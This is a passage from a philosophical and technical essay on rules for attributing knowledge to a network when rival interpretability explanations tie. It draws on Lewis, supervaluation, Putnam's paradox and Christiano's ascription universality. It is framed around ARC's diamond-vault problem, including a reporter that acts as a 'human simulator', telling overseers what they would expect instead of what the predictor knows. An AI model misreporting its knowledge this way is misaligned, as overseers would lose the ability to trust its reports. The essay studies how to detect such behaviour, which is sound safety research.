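Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about laws of nature. David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, holds that a regularity is a law if it belongs to the ideal system of truths about the world, the one that best combines simplicity with information. If several systems tie for best, he requires the regularity to belong to "every ideal system", just as the every-explanation rule requires every best explanation to support an attribution of knowledge.

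Lewis later changed his mind. Loew and Jaag, in *What Humeans should say about tied best systems*, trace the bracketed clause to his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, and report that by 1994 he required a single best system and held that if several tie, there are no laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* attributes his revisions of 1986 and 1994 to problems with physical probability, but in the 1994 text he also objects to the earlier clause on the grounds that if the tied systems share very little, counting only their common regularities could leave almost no laws. He hoped that one system would turn out to be best under any reasonable standard. *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (2025) still lists ties among the common complaints about his account.

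If we applied Lewis's later view to knowledge, a model with tied explanations would know nothing. On input 11, it would not know that the switches match, although both explanations support this. Lewis's earlier view suits knowledge better, because the definition of knowledge requires the explanations to agree only on the claim in question. But his worry about small overlaps also applies to knowledge.

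Loew and Jaag discuss a case from the philosopher Hall in which physicists have narrowed the fundamental laws down to two theories, Safe and Sorry. The theories are equally simple and agree about everything that ever happens. They differ only about an experiment in a powerful particle collider, which the physicists never run. The experiment would go smoothly if Safe is true and cause a second Big Bang if Sorry is true. If the laws are what the two theories have in common, the laws do not settle what would have happened if the experiment had been run. Hall prefers to say that it is indeterminate what the laws are, which is closer to a supervaluation.

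In a harmless version of the case, the experiment would confirm one theory or the other. Hall argues that on a view like Lewis's, physicists who knew of the tie would have no reason to run the experiment, because they would already know everything about the laws. Loew and Jaag reply that running it would give the world a single set of laws, and that these would explain more.

The same question arises for networks. If *B* contains whatever explanations have survived the tests so far, a new test can eliminate one of them and increase what the model "knows" without any change to its weights. It makes more sense to define *B* as the explanations that would survive every possible test of a stated kind, including tests nobody has run. The two-switch network would still have a tie, because each of its explanations passes every interchange intervention on its own variables.

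### Necessary and relevant hypotheses

In logic-based abduction, which reasons from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it, a hypothesis is *necessary* if it occurs in every explanation and *relevant* if it occurs in at least one. *Complexity of faceted explanations in propositional abduction* credits Eiter and Gottlob (1995) with showing that deciding either property is, in general, a problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That is one level above NP, whose hardest problems have no known fast algorithm. Modern solvers can still handle many cases.

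Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, apply the terms "relevant" and "necessary" to the inputs of a classifier. They explain a decision by a set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would lose the guarantee. In one example, the classifier outputs 1 if at least two of its first three features are 1, and it ignores a fourth. When all four are 1, any two of the first three guarantee the output, so there are three explanations: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Each of the first three features is relevant, but none is necessary. In another example, the explanations are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, so feature 1 is necessary.

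Necessity is often easier to check than relevance, even though it concerns every explanation. A feature is necessary exactly when fixing all the other features does not guarantee the decision, so one test is enough, without listing the explanations. This test is fast for decision trees and for monotonic classifiers (where raising a feature never lowers the output). Showing that a feature is relevant requires finding a minimal set that contains it. Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, though it is fast for decision trees.

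The shortcut works because a set of features that guarantees a decision still guarantees it when we add more features. This need not be true of circuits inside a network. A circuit may give the right output alone but the wrong one after we add a component that pushes the output the other way. So the every-explanation rule may require searching through the explanations themselves, and ARC already worries that even one may be hard to find.

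Necessity also differs from support, since several explanations can settle the same claim even if they have no part in common.

### More explanations, less knowledge

Adding an explanation to *B* can enlarge the pool of inputs but never shrink it, so each new tie either reduces the knowledge attributed to the model or leaves it unchanged. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, larger networks had more explanations, so this rule might attribute less knowledge to a larger, more capable network than to a small one.

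However, a new explanation reduces knowledge only if it groups *x* with an input not already in the pool, so adding any number of relabelled versions of Explanation 1 would change nothing.

Some apparent ties may also result from treating impossible inputs as possible. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that the number of redundant explanations of a classifier can explode if we ignore constraints between its features. They can discard the redundant ones by comparing each explanation's *coverage*, the set of cases it explains. These points weaken the objection, but it still holds for genuine rivals such as the two explanations of the switches. Because every best explanation must support an attribution of knowledge, one such rival among a thousand rules out as many attributions as five hundred that agree with it would.

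### Redundant mechanisms

A network can also lose knowledge under the rule when it gains a second mechanism that does the same job. In one version of the two-switch network, the only hidden neurons compute OR and AND. Explanation 2 fails for this network, so on input 11 it knows that both switches are on. We can then add two neurons that compute "only *a*" and "only *b*", and make the network output 1 if either pair indicates that exactly one switch is on.

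Adding the two neurons doesn't change any outputs, and the OR and AND neurons work as before. But either pair can now produce the behaviour without the other. If researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the outputs, the two explanations tie, and the network no longer counts as knowing that both switches are on.

An exact copy of the OR and AND neurons would not have done this, because an explanation that cites the copy sorts the inputs in the same way as one that cites the original. In this respect the rule is better than a stricter one that requires the same component to appear in every explanation. Under the stricter rule, even an exact copy would make both mechanisms unnecessary, just as no feature is necessary in the two-out-of-three vote.

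One reply to the objection is to test explanations on the whole network, without removing the other pair. If Explanation 1 refers only to the OR and AND neurons, it wrongly implies that switching off the OR neuron on input 10 will change the output to 0. The output stays at 1 because the other pair of neurons still produces it. Explanation 2 fails in the same way. An explanation that includes both pairs passes and supports "both switches are on".

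This reply assumes that researchers must locate each variable in the neurons that compute it. If they can also use weighted sums of neurons from both pairs, Explanations 1 and 2 each pass every interchange intervention again, as they did in the network with three hidden neurons. To recover the lost knowledge, researchers would then have to score the longer, more complete explanation above both. That would change which explanations are best, and the every-explanation rule would give the right answer.

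### Agreeing on "P or Q"

Suppose a thief covers the lens and also alters the camera's timestamps. Under one best explanation, the predictor has a variable that is on exactly when something covers the lens. Under a rival explanation, the variable is on exactly when someone has altered the timestamps. Both explanations support the claim that the thief did at least one of these things, but each specific claim has the support of only one explanation. So the predictor knows that the thief covered the lens or altered the timestamps, without knowing either specific claim.

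People are often in this position, as when a detective knows that one of two suspects is guilty but not which. Oddly, neither explanation describes a predictor in this position, because under each the predictor has specific information about what the thief did.

Supervaluation gives a more accurate description. "The predictor knows that the lens is covered, or it knows that the timestamps are wrong" is true under both explanations, although neither half is true under both, just as Fine's blob is pink or red without definitely being either. This claim is stronger than "the predictor knows that at least one of these happened", which is all the every-explanation rule supports. The weaker claim may be enough for an owner deciding only whether to trust the video, but it is less helpful to one choosing between sending a guard to uncover the lens and a technician to fix the clock.

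Sometimes no single explanation could match the rule's verdicts. Suppose there are three inputs, *u*, *v* and *w*, and one explanation groups *u* with *v* while another groups *v* with *w*. On *u* the pool is {*u*, *v*}, so the model knows that the input is not *w*. On *v* the pool contains all three inputs, so the model knows nothing about which of them it has received. To give both verdicts, a single explanation's variables would have to be in the same state on *u* and *v*, and in the same state on *v* and *w*, but in different states on *u* and *w*, which is impossible. The rule identifies what the explanations have in common, which need not describe how any network works.

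### One contrived explanation

A single contrived explanation can block an attribution of knowledge, however many good explanations support it. Such an explanation is easy to construct by treating the whole mechanism as a single step. For the two switches, a third explanation might be that one XOR gate connects them directly to the output. This reproduces all four outputs, and no interchange intervention can refute it, because it has no intermediate variables to intervene on. For the same reason, it puts all four inputs in one group and supports only claims that are true of all four.

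If this explanation ties with the other two, the network knows nothing about the switches. On input 11, it would not even know that they match, although its output shows that they do. We could avoid this result by counting the output as a variable in every explanation, but the contrived explanation would still rule out any knowledge of the switches beyond what the output shows.

Lewis faced the same problem with laws. Given any system of truths *S*, we can invent a predicate *F* that applies to everything in a world where *S* holds and to nothing in any other world. The single axiom "everything is *F*" then expresses the whole of *S*. Even the most detailed system would be perfectly simple, so the ideal system would include every truth, and every regularity would be a law. To exclude predicates like *F*, Lewis considers only systems whose axioms refer solely to perfectly natural properties.

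The equivalent for networks is to restrict the steps that an explanation may use, or to adopt other criteria that exclude contrived explanations before looking for ties. Any rule for handling ties needs such criteria, because if a single XOR gate counted as shorter than the alternatives, the contrived explanation would be the unique best one and the rule would make no difference. The every-explanation rule needs especially thorough criteria, because a contrived explanation that only ties for best can still block an attribution of knowledge.

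### The cost of attributing too little

The every-explanation rule is a natural way to make "unambiguously" precise in ARC's standard for when a training method fails. If every best explanation supports "the diamond is gone" but the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, the builder cannot excuse the failure by choosing a different best explanation.

The same caution makes the rule a weak test of success, because a wrong answer counts against the reporter only if the rule attributes the relevant knowledge to the predictor. Suppose a thief replaces a diamond with a fake, and only one of two best explanations of the predictor's forecast includes a variable for the theft. Under the rule, the predictor did not know about the theft, so the reporter's answer that the diamond is in place does not count against it.

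On all four inputs to the two-switch network, the rule attributes to the network only the knowledge of whether the switches match. The output already shows this, so there is nothing left to elicit. But in the version with three hidden neurons, the position of each switch is easy to read from the activations. A reporter trained to give only the information that the rule attributes to the network would leave out both positions.

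A partial remedy is to use three verdicts, as a supervaluation does: the model knows P, it does not know P, or the best explanations disagree. The owner of the vault could then treat disagreement about the diamond as a reason to inspect the pedestal. This would catch the theft in the example, but only if researchers had found the explanation that includes a variable for it.

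## Attributing knowledge when at least one best explanation supports it

The any-explanation rule credits a network with everything that at least one of its best explanations supports. As before, *B* is the set of best explanations and *G(E, x)* is the group of inputs that *E*'s variables do not distinguish from *x*:

*The model knows P on x if and only if, for at least one E in B, P is true of every input in G(E, x).*

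Under this rule, the network with two switches always knows the positions of both. On input 10, Explanation 2 has a variable for "only *a*", so the network knows that exactly one switch is on and which one it is. On input 11, Explanation 1 has a variable for AND, so the network knows that both are on. The other two inputs work in the same way.

This seems right for the version with three hidden neurons, since anyone can read both positions from the activations. The rule also works well with redundant mechanisms. If someone adds neurons for "only *a*" and "only *b*" to a network that already computes OR and AND, the new tie can add to the knowledge attributed to the network but cannot remove any. It also doesn't matter if a contrived explanation that supports almost nothing, such as a single XOR gate, ties for best.

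ARC's criteria are similar in that they require only *some* feature that tracks the fact and lowers the loss. If the SmartVault predictor has two working tampering detectors, either one is enough. But ARC's criteria apply to features the network actually uses, while the any-explanation rule applies to explanations, and two rival explanations cannot both be right about which features the network uses. The rule is therefore more permissive than ARC's criteria whenever a tied explanation is wrong.

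### Knowledge that does not combine

Explanation 1 describes a network that can tell 11 from 00 but not 10 from 01, and Explanation 2 describes the reverse. The any-explanation rule attributes both abilities to the network, although neither explanation supports its having both. Neither explanation describes a network that always knows both positions, because that would require four states, one for each input, and each explanation's variables take only three.

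A predictor can also know each of two facts about a single input without knowing that both are true. Suppose the thief covers the lens and alters the timestamps, and one best explanation has a variable only for the lens while a rival has one only for the timestamps. The predictor then knows that the lens is covered and knows that the timestamps are wrong, but not that both are true, because neither explanation supports that. A company can be in this position if one office has heard about the lens, another has heard about the timestamps, and the staff of the two offices never talk. The analogy is imperfect, because the company has two separate offices, whereas rival explanations are competing accounts of the same mechanism.

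What the model knows on *x* is closed under conjunction only if one of the groups *G(E, x)* lies inside all the others. The two-switch example meets this condition on every input. The smallest group comes from Explanation 1 on inputs 00 and 11, and from Explanation 2 on 01 and 10. But suppose there are three inputs, *u*, *v* and *w*, and one explanation groups *u* with *v* while another groups *v* with *w*. Then neither group containing *v* lies inside the other. On *v*, the model knows that the input is not *w* and knows that it is not *u*, but does not know that it is *v*.

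Logicians have a theory with the same structure, called *subvaluationism*. *Vagueness* (Cobreros 2013) gives an introduction to the theory, which Hyde applied to vague language in 1997. A subvaluationist counts a sentence as true if at least one admissible way of making it precise makes it true, whereas a supervaluationist requires every admissible way to do so. Suppose Tim is a borderline case of "thin". Competent speakers treat "Tim is thin" and "Tim is not thin" alike, so it would be odd for one to be true and the other false. A supervaluationist concludes that neither is true, and a subvaluationist concludes that both are. "Tim is thin and not thin" is still never true, because no single way of drawing the line makes it true.

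In ordinary propositional logic, a subvaluationist can keep every classical inference from one premise but not every inference from two, and the same is true of the any-explanation rule. A model that knows P also knows whatever follows from P alone, but it can know both P and "if P then Q" without knowing Q. For example, the explanation with the timestamp variable supports "if the lens is covered, the thief did both", since it already supports "the thief altered the timestamps". The other explanation supports "the lens is covered", but neither explanation supports "the thief did both".

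Hyde's treatment of the sorites paradox suggests that the argument about the thief equivocates on "knows". The paradox starts from a man with no hair and argues, adding one hair at a time, that a man with a full head of hair is bald. Cobreros reports that a subvaluationist can say this argument equivocates if vagueness is a kind of ambiguity, because its steps are not all true in the same sense of "bald". Likewise, "knows" means "knows according to the first explanation" in one premise about the thief and "knows according to the second" in the other.

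### Contradictory beliefs

The rule never attributes knowledge of both P and not-P, since known claims are true. Beliefs can be false and have no such protection.

We can define belief similarly by comparing *x* only with ordinary inputs. Under explanation *E*, the model believes P on *x* if at least one ordinary input puts *E*'s variables in the same state as *x* does, and P is true of every such input. P may still be false of *x*, because *x* itself may not be ordinary.

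Suppose that in ordinary footage, the diamond is in the vault exactly when an object is on the pedestal, and exactly when a scale under the pedestal registers the right weight. One best explanation of the predictor has a variable for whether an object is on the pedestal, and another has a variable for whether the weight is right. A thief then replaces the diamond with a fake that is too light. Under the first explanation, the predictor believes that the diamond is in the vault, and under the second, it believes that the diamond is gone. If one best explanation is enough to attribute a belief, the predictor has both beliefs, although no explanation describes it as holding contradictory ones.

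### Ascription universality

Before ARC posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, used much the same idea to set a standard for overseers. He wanted to define when an overseer, meaning a question-answering system such as a large team of people working with AI tools, understands everything that some simpler computation understands. We can easily find the overseer's beliefs by asking, but the computation may not answer questions, so somebody has to ascribe beliefs to it.

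Christiano describes several ways of attributing knowledge to a computation. We could feed it questions in some encoding and take its answers at face value. We could treat a chess program as trying to win and work out what it must believe for its moves to make sense, such as that Black wins a certain line of play. Or we could ask what the output depends on, so that if a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, it "knows" that the number is prime. We could also ascribe separate beliefs to different parts of a computation, or to a bilingual system's behaviour in Spanish and in English.

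These methods can disagree, and Christiano does not try to pick one. He doubts that there is a unique answer even to what a particular human "really" believes. A commenter on the post objected that behaviour never determines an agent's beliefs, so the interpreter ends up prescribing them. Christiano accepts that there may be no fact of the matter. He requires the overseer to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. If, under even one of these, the computation has an insight that the overseer lacks, the overseer does not meet this requirement.

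He compares beliefs because he had no definition of knowledge or of justified belief. The obvious comparison would require the overseer to be more accurate about every quantity, but no overseer could manage this, since even learning a true fact shifts some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano instead makes the comparison from the standpoint of a judge, who might be one of the people deciding whether to rely on the overseer. Let *J* be the judge's expectations, *A* the overseer's, and *C* the expectations that some ascription gives to the computation. Then *A* *dominates* *C*, from the judge's standpoint, if

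*J[X | Φ(A, C)] = J[A[X] | Φ(A, C)]*

for every bounded quantity *X* and every "nice" property *Φ* of the two sets of expectations. A nice property is roughly one that is simple to define and that finitely many approximate values are enough to confirm. So whatever the judge learns about the two sets of expectations, the judge's estimate of *X* equals the estimate that the judge expects from the overseer.

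Suppose the judge learns that the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance the diamond is gone, while the predictor, under some ascription, puts the chance at 90%. If the overseer dominates, the judge still says 10%. If the judge would move to 50%, the overseer does not dominate, because the judge must think the predictor may have noticed something the overseer missed.

Dominance avoids the problem with conjunction. Suppose that, to match two different ascriptions, the overseer assigns more than 99% to "the lens is covered" and more than 99% to "the timestamps are wrong". If we take these two facts as *Φ*, the condition requires the judge to assign more than 99% to each claim, and therefore more than 98% to both together. It then requires the judge to expect the overseer to assign more than 98% to both together as well. The overseer therefore has to combine the two claims, even though the predictor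 is credited with knowing each one separately.

Some computations are too sophisticated for any fixed overseer, so Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the computation's, ideally staying only slightly ahead. In practice the overseer might also inspect the computation. A family of overseers is *ascription universal* if, for every computation, the corresponding overseer dominates all the beliefs that any reasonable ascription gives it. The result depends on the judge, because an overseer must know everything the judge knows. Another reader pointed out that this includes a random number the judge has just thought of, and Christiano agreed that a better definition would relax this requirement.

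Christiano's standard can be permissive because wild ascriptions are easy to match. For example, someone could claim that an adding program has beliefs about which operations please God. The judge has no reason to think these beliefs are accurate, so learning about them would not change the judge's estimates, and the overseer loses nothing by ignoring them. Christiano argues that the hard ascriptions to match are those where the computation has done work that makes its beliefs accurate. A lucky guess is also harmless because the judge cannot know that it is lucky.

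### Reading anything into a network

Far-fetched attributions of knowledge are a serious problem for the any-explanation rule, because the rule has no judge to discount them. If we may translate a network's activations into claims however we like, we can interpret almost any network as knowing almost anything.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language in the 1970s, which *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen 1997) quotes at length. The argument starts with a theory that is consistent and fits every observation but might still be false, and that correctly says there are infinitely many things. Logic guarantees that the theory has a *model*, a structure in which all its sentences are true, with exactly as many objects as the world contains. If we pair each object in the model with a thing in the world, and let the theory's words refer according to this pairing, every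 sentence of the theory is true of the world. In a simpler version, summarised in PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, we just shuffle which objects the words refer to, so that "cat" might refer to cherries.

If a network's activations are different for each input, then for any claim about the input, some function of the activations equals 1 exactly when the claim is true. A contributor to an online discussion of ELK used this to argue that even a reporter that translates the predictor's internal states could be useless. Training rewards the reporter for agreeing with people's answers, so it could work out what a person would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes that answer true. It would technically be translating, but it would give the same answers as ARC's human simulator.

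We might hope that interventions would rule out such interpretations, since they test what the activations do as well as what they correlate with. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that they do not if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. The translation, or *alignment map*, converts each layer's activations into new coordinates and back without losing anything, and the experimenter intervenes on the new coordinates. The theorem says that any algorithm for a task fits any network under some such map, given five assumptions:

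- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

In experiments, a good fit did not require the last assumption. The researchers tested an algorithm for the John and Mary task with a single variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the results of interchange interventions matched the algorithm's predictions perfectly in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

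ARC's criteria would not credit a random network with knowing the order of the names, because nothing in the network lowers its loss. Trained networks are harder to deal with. If we judge explanations by the algorithm's length and its success under interventions but ignore the complexity of the map, all the shortest algorithms for the task tie for best. The any-explanation rule then attributes to the network any knowledge that at least one of them supports.

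However, a network cannot count as knowing information it has discarded. For example, if its only hidden neurons compute OR and AND, it cannot count as knowing which switch is on when only one is. This limit may exclude very little in practice, since the same study shows that, ignoring rounding, untrained transformers (the usual design for language models) almost always keep all their inputs distinct.

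Lewis (1984), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks reference must have some further constraint. Putnam had argued that stating any proposed constraint only adds more theory, whose words we could then reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis answers that an interpretation has to obey the constraint itself, not just make a description of it true. His own candidate is *eligibility*. Things and classes are more eligible when their boundaries follow real similarities in nature, and less eligible when they are miscellaneous, such as the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. An interpretation is better the more eligible its referents are, though we may accept some less eligible ones to make more of the theory true.

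Researchers can satisfy a constraint of this kind by restricting the maps before they search. The most common choice is to allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the activations. In a Pythia language model, the fit under linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a more flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout. This makes linear maps look more informative, but the researchers could not give an argument for this intuition, and even linear maps sometimes fitted better than the model's own performance would suggest. There is also evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map might miss. Lewis can appeal to nature to say which referents are eligible, but there is no agreed list of eligible variables for a neural network.

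### Who does the hard work

Christiano restricts reasonable ascriptions to those in which "the ascription itself isn't doing the 'hard work'," but he leaves this informal. The restriction is still needed alongside dominance. Without it, an ascription could contain a powerful vault simulator and report the simulator's conclusions as the beliefs of a program that adds numbers. The judge would have good reason to trust those conclusions, and the overseer would have to match a simulator that the program does not contain.

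Van Fraassen's reply to Putnam suggests one way to make the restriction more exact. It distinguishes the existence of a mapping from our ability to specify one. A perfect sphere has many possible coordinate systems, but we cannot pick out a north pole unless something already distinguishes one point from the rest. Van Fraassen thinks this dissolves the paradox for our own language, where we can simply say that "cat" refers to cats. He grants that it does not help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, and researchers studying a network are closer to the anthropologists' position. The distinction is still useful for the predictor. A map whose value is 1 exactly when the diamond is in the vault may well exist, but to write it down as a list of cases we would first need to find out where the diamond was in each one.

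This suggests measuring how much work the network saves us:

*saving = cost of computing P from the input − cost of computing P from the activations*

An ascription does too much of the computation itself if computing the proposition from the activations saves few operations compared with computing it from the input. For the three-neuron network, we can count each gate or subtraction as one operation. "Both switches are on" takes one operation from the input and none from the activations, where it is *h₃*, so the saving is 1. "Only *a* is on" takes one operation from the input and one from the activations (*h₁ − h₃*), so the saving is 0. By this test, the network knows on input 11 that both switches are on, but does not know on input 10 that only *a* is on. If we count "*a* and not *b*" as two gates instead of one, it knows both.

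In a toy network, then, the test's result depends on how we count gates. The counting method would matter less for the vault, where predicting from the plan and past footage whether a thief will swap the diamond could take billions of operations. Under this test, a network also doesn't count as knowing facts that are plain in its input, but an overseer can read those facts from the input too.

The saving is a better criterion than simplicity alone. Christiano considers a predictor that simulates a room containing two people, Alice and Bob, atom by atom. Extracting a fact about Alice from the positions of atoms takes a complicated map, so under a limit on complexity the predictor might not count as knowing anything about her. But using the map could still take far less computation than running the simulation, in which case the saving is large. Christiano assumes that beliefs about Alice and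 Bob can be ascribed to the computation in some reasonable way, but admits that the meaning of "reasonable" becomes unclear here.

The test has two weaknesses. There is no general method for finding the most efficient way to compute something, so we can only estimate how much computation is saved. Someone also has to decide how much is enough. This threshold matters a great deal under the any-explanation rule, because a single far-fetched explanation that barely meets it is enough to add to the knowledge attributed to the model.

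A more practical test is to fit the map on some cases and try it on others. In the random-network experiment, the maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. But to score a map for "the diamond is in the vault", we need cases where we know the answer, and a map that works like ARC's human simulator would pass on all of those.

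### The costs of attributing too much

When we set a standard for an overseer, attributing too much knowledge is safer than attributing too little. Suppose again that a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, and only one of two best explanations includes a variable for the theft. Under the any-explanation rule, the predictor knew about the theft, so a reporter that says the diamond is in place has failed, and its builder cannot excuse the failure by choosing the other explanation. If the predictor did not really know, the builder has to meet a stricter requirement than necessary.

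That drawback can still be serious. A standard that includes far-fetched ascriptions may reject good methods, or may be impossible to meet because it requires answers the predictor never computed. The any-explanation rule removes the protection that ARC's word "unambiguously" gives builders against this.

Over-attribution is more dangerous when we use a model's knowledge to find out about the world. The definition guarantees that whatever the predictor knows is true, but the owner of the vault cannot use this guarantee, because establishing that the predictor *knows* the diamond is safe would require checking that the diamond is safe. The owner can only find out what the predictor believes under each explanation. In the case of the light fake, one explanation supports the belief that the diamond is in the vault, so an owner who accepts any supporting explanation will do nothing about the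 thief.

Under the same rule, the owner would also have concluded that the predictor believes the diamond is gone. Acting on that belief when it is false leads to an unnecessary inspection, while acting on a false belief that the diamond is safe can lead to its loss. An owner could reasonably raise the alarm if at least one best explanation supports a theft, and call it off only if every best explanation supports the diamond being in the vault.

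## Choosing, weighting or merging tied explanations

The every-explanation rule and the any-explanation rule both leave the explanations tied. We could instead try to remove the tie by adding criteria until one explanation is best, weighting the explanations, or merging them. Or we could accept that there is sometimes no fact about what a network knows.

### Explanatory virtues

Interpretability researchers have already had to choose between rivals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at what looked like valid explanations of the same model, although the two mechanisms were inconsistent. To help with such choices, they collect *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science, which are properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include:

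- *Accuracy:* the probability that the explanation gives to the observations researchers used to build it.
- *Fruitfulness:* the probability that it gives to observations they did not yet have.
- *Simplicity:* how few entities it mentions, or how short it is.
- *Co-explanation:* how much better it predicts several observations together than one at a time.
- *Being hard to vary:* no small edit to the explanation would increase log(accuracy) − complexity.

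Most of these don't help with the network that has two switches and three hidden neurons. Both explanations get all four outputs right, and there are no other inputs on which one could do better. Both could also be hard to vary, because the definition requires only a local maximum, and there can be several equally high local maxima.

A more promising criterion is whether an explanation's parts also account for other things the network does. Suppose the network has a second output, which lights a lamp when both switches are on. Explanation 1 already has a variable for AND, so it needs no new variable to cover the lamp. Explanation 2 needs a third variable, because "only *a*" and "only *b*" have the same values when both switches are on as when both are off. Explanation 1 is now shorter. If the lamp came on when only *a* was on, Explanation 2 would be shorter instead. This is better than choosing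 at random, because the result depends on a fact about the network. Some evidence suggests it would also help with trained networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, though many remained.

But some ties cannot be broken by any reasonable preference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations that a symmetry of the model turns into each other. A preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. XOR has such a symmetry. If we swap the labels "on" and "off" for both switch *b* and the output, the function is still XOR, but Explanation 1 now groups the inputs as Explanation 2 did before. So we cannot choose between them using a criterion that depends only on the function and not on which position we call "on".

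### A difference of one gate

Counting gates differently could break the tie, but which explanation comes out simpler depends on which gates we treat as basic. So far "*a* and not *b*" has counted as one gate. If NOT counts separately, Explanation 1 needs four gates and Explanation 2 needs five. If OR and "*a* and not *b*" are the only basic gates, AND has to be built from two "and not" gates, as "*a* and not (*a* and not *b*)", and Explanation 1 is longer.

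| Basic gates | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | On input 11, does the network know that both switches are on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, AND, "*a* and not *b*" | 3 | 3 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| OR, AND, NOT | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| OR, "*a* and not *b*" | 4 | 3 | No |

The network is the same in every row, so a difference of one gate should not decide what it knows. Méloux and colleagues similarly question whether one extra node is enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even after choosing only the smallest circuits.

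This problem also arises outside logic gates, because the length of any description depends on the language. Translating between two languages can add a fixed amount to the length. If one explanation is shorter by less than that amount, it may no longer be shorter in the other language. A large difference is more informative because it would survive translation. We could therefore treat every explanation within a set margin of the shortest as tied for best. But this produces more ties, and we would still need a rule for them.

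Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities, the length of the description in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They warn that these measures can rank explanations differently, and consider the right measure for interpretability an open question. Their most encouraging example is sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. They report that minimising description length, instead of the number of active features, ensured a unique set of features. This result concerns descriptions of activations, and does not show that a network's behaviour has only one shortest explanation.

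### Stricter causal requirements

After finding many explanations of XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues suggested borrowing stricter requirements from the theory of causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for every state of the network, and researchers would need a causal reason for leaving anything out.

Both explanations of the switches meet this standard, because what each leaves out makes no difference to the behaviour. The activations of the three hidden neurons can vary in three independent ways, but each explanation has only two variables, so each leaves something out. Explanation 1 leaves out the difference between *h₁* and *h₂*. If we raise one and lower the other by the same amount, OR, AND and the output all stay the same. Explanation 2 leaves out any change that raises all three neurons equally, which has no effect on "only *a*", "only *b*" or the output (*h₁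 + h₂ − 2h₃*).

A common version of causal abstraction breaks the tie by requiring that each neuron belong to at most one variable. Explanation 1 can satisfy this requirement. We can place AND in *h₃* and OR in the pair *h₁* and *h₂*, and every interchange intervention still gives the output that Explanation 1 predicts. Explanation 2 cannot satisfy it. Its variables are whether only *a* is on and whether only *b* is on, and neither can be determined from a single neuron. Each variable therefore needs at least two neurons, but there are only three in total.

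So on input 11 the network knows that both switches are on, while on input 10 it knows only that exactly one is. The second conclusion is hard to accept, since *h₁* is a copy of switch *a*. The result also depends on treating individual neurons as the natural units of the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that variables in real networks may share neurons, and if we allow this, the tie returns.

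### Stating the assumptions

The claim that each neuron belongs to only one variable is an *identification assumption*, a condition under which the evidence supports one conclusion and excludes its rivals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state these assumptions whenever they make causal claims about a network. They list typical assumptions for each method. For example, copying activations from one run to another shows which components produce a behaviour only if the chosen components account for every causal pathway and the copying doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Conclusions from sparse autoencoders depend on the features being the model's real units. Lin and Liu cite an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption, in which about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same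 data.

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Eight of the ten wholly or partly relied on a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour, without separating it from the assumptions needed for a causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so we cannot tell from the audit how common this is. But their distinction between validating an explanation and identifying it applies to the two switches, since both explanations pass every validation test.

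They also ask researchers to say how a conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the switches, we could say that if each neuron serves one variable, the network knows on input 11 that both switches are on, but if variables can share neurons, the explanations disagree. Reporting both results is more informative than reporting either one alone.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that evidence usually narrows the candidate explanations to an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. We can still identify a quantity if it has the same value throughout the class, so a model can count as knowing P even if several explanations remain.

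Joshi and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the class when its explanations disagree about P: new interventions, more varied data, and further assumptions. If a sentiment and a topic always changed together in the text, it would be impossible to tell from that text which of them a feature tracks, and more varied data would help. A vault owner has the same problem if every diamond-like object in the footage is a diamond. Adding footage of known fakes would help, though not with a fake that fools everyone who labels the footage.

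The remedy also depends on what causes the tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes *underspecification*, where many explanations fit because we allow too many kinds of explanation, from *overdetermination*, where the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. It recommends restricting the allowed explanations in the first case and running more targeted interventions in the second. When several explanations pass every test, dropping a test can't break the tie, because they will all still pass and others may too.

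### Attributing knowledge by degree

If no criterion selects a single explanation, we can give each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and define:

*degree to which the model knows P on x = total weight of the best explanations that support P on x*

We can then say that the model knows P if this degree reaches some threshold. A threshold of 1 gives the every-explanation rule, as long as every explanation has a positive weight. A threshold just above 0 gives the any-explanation rule.

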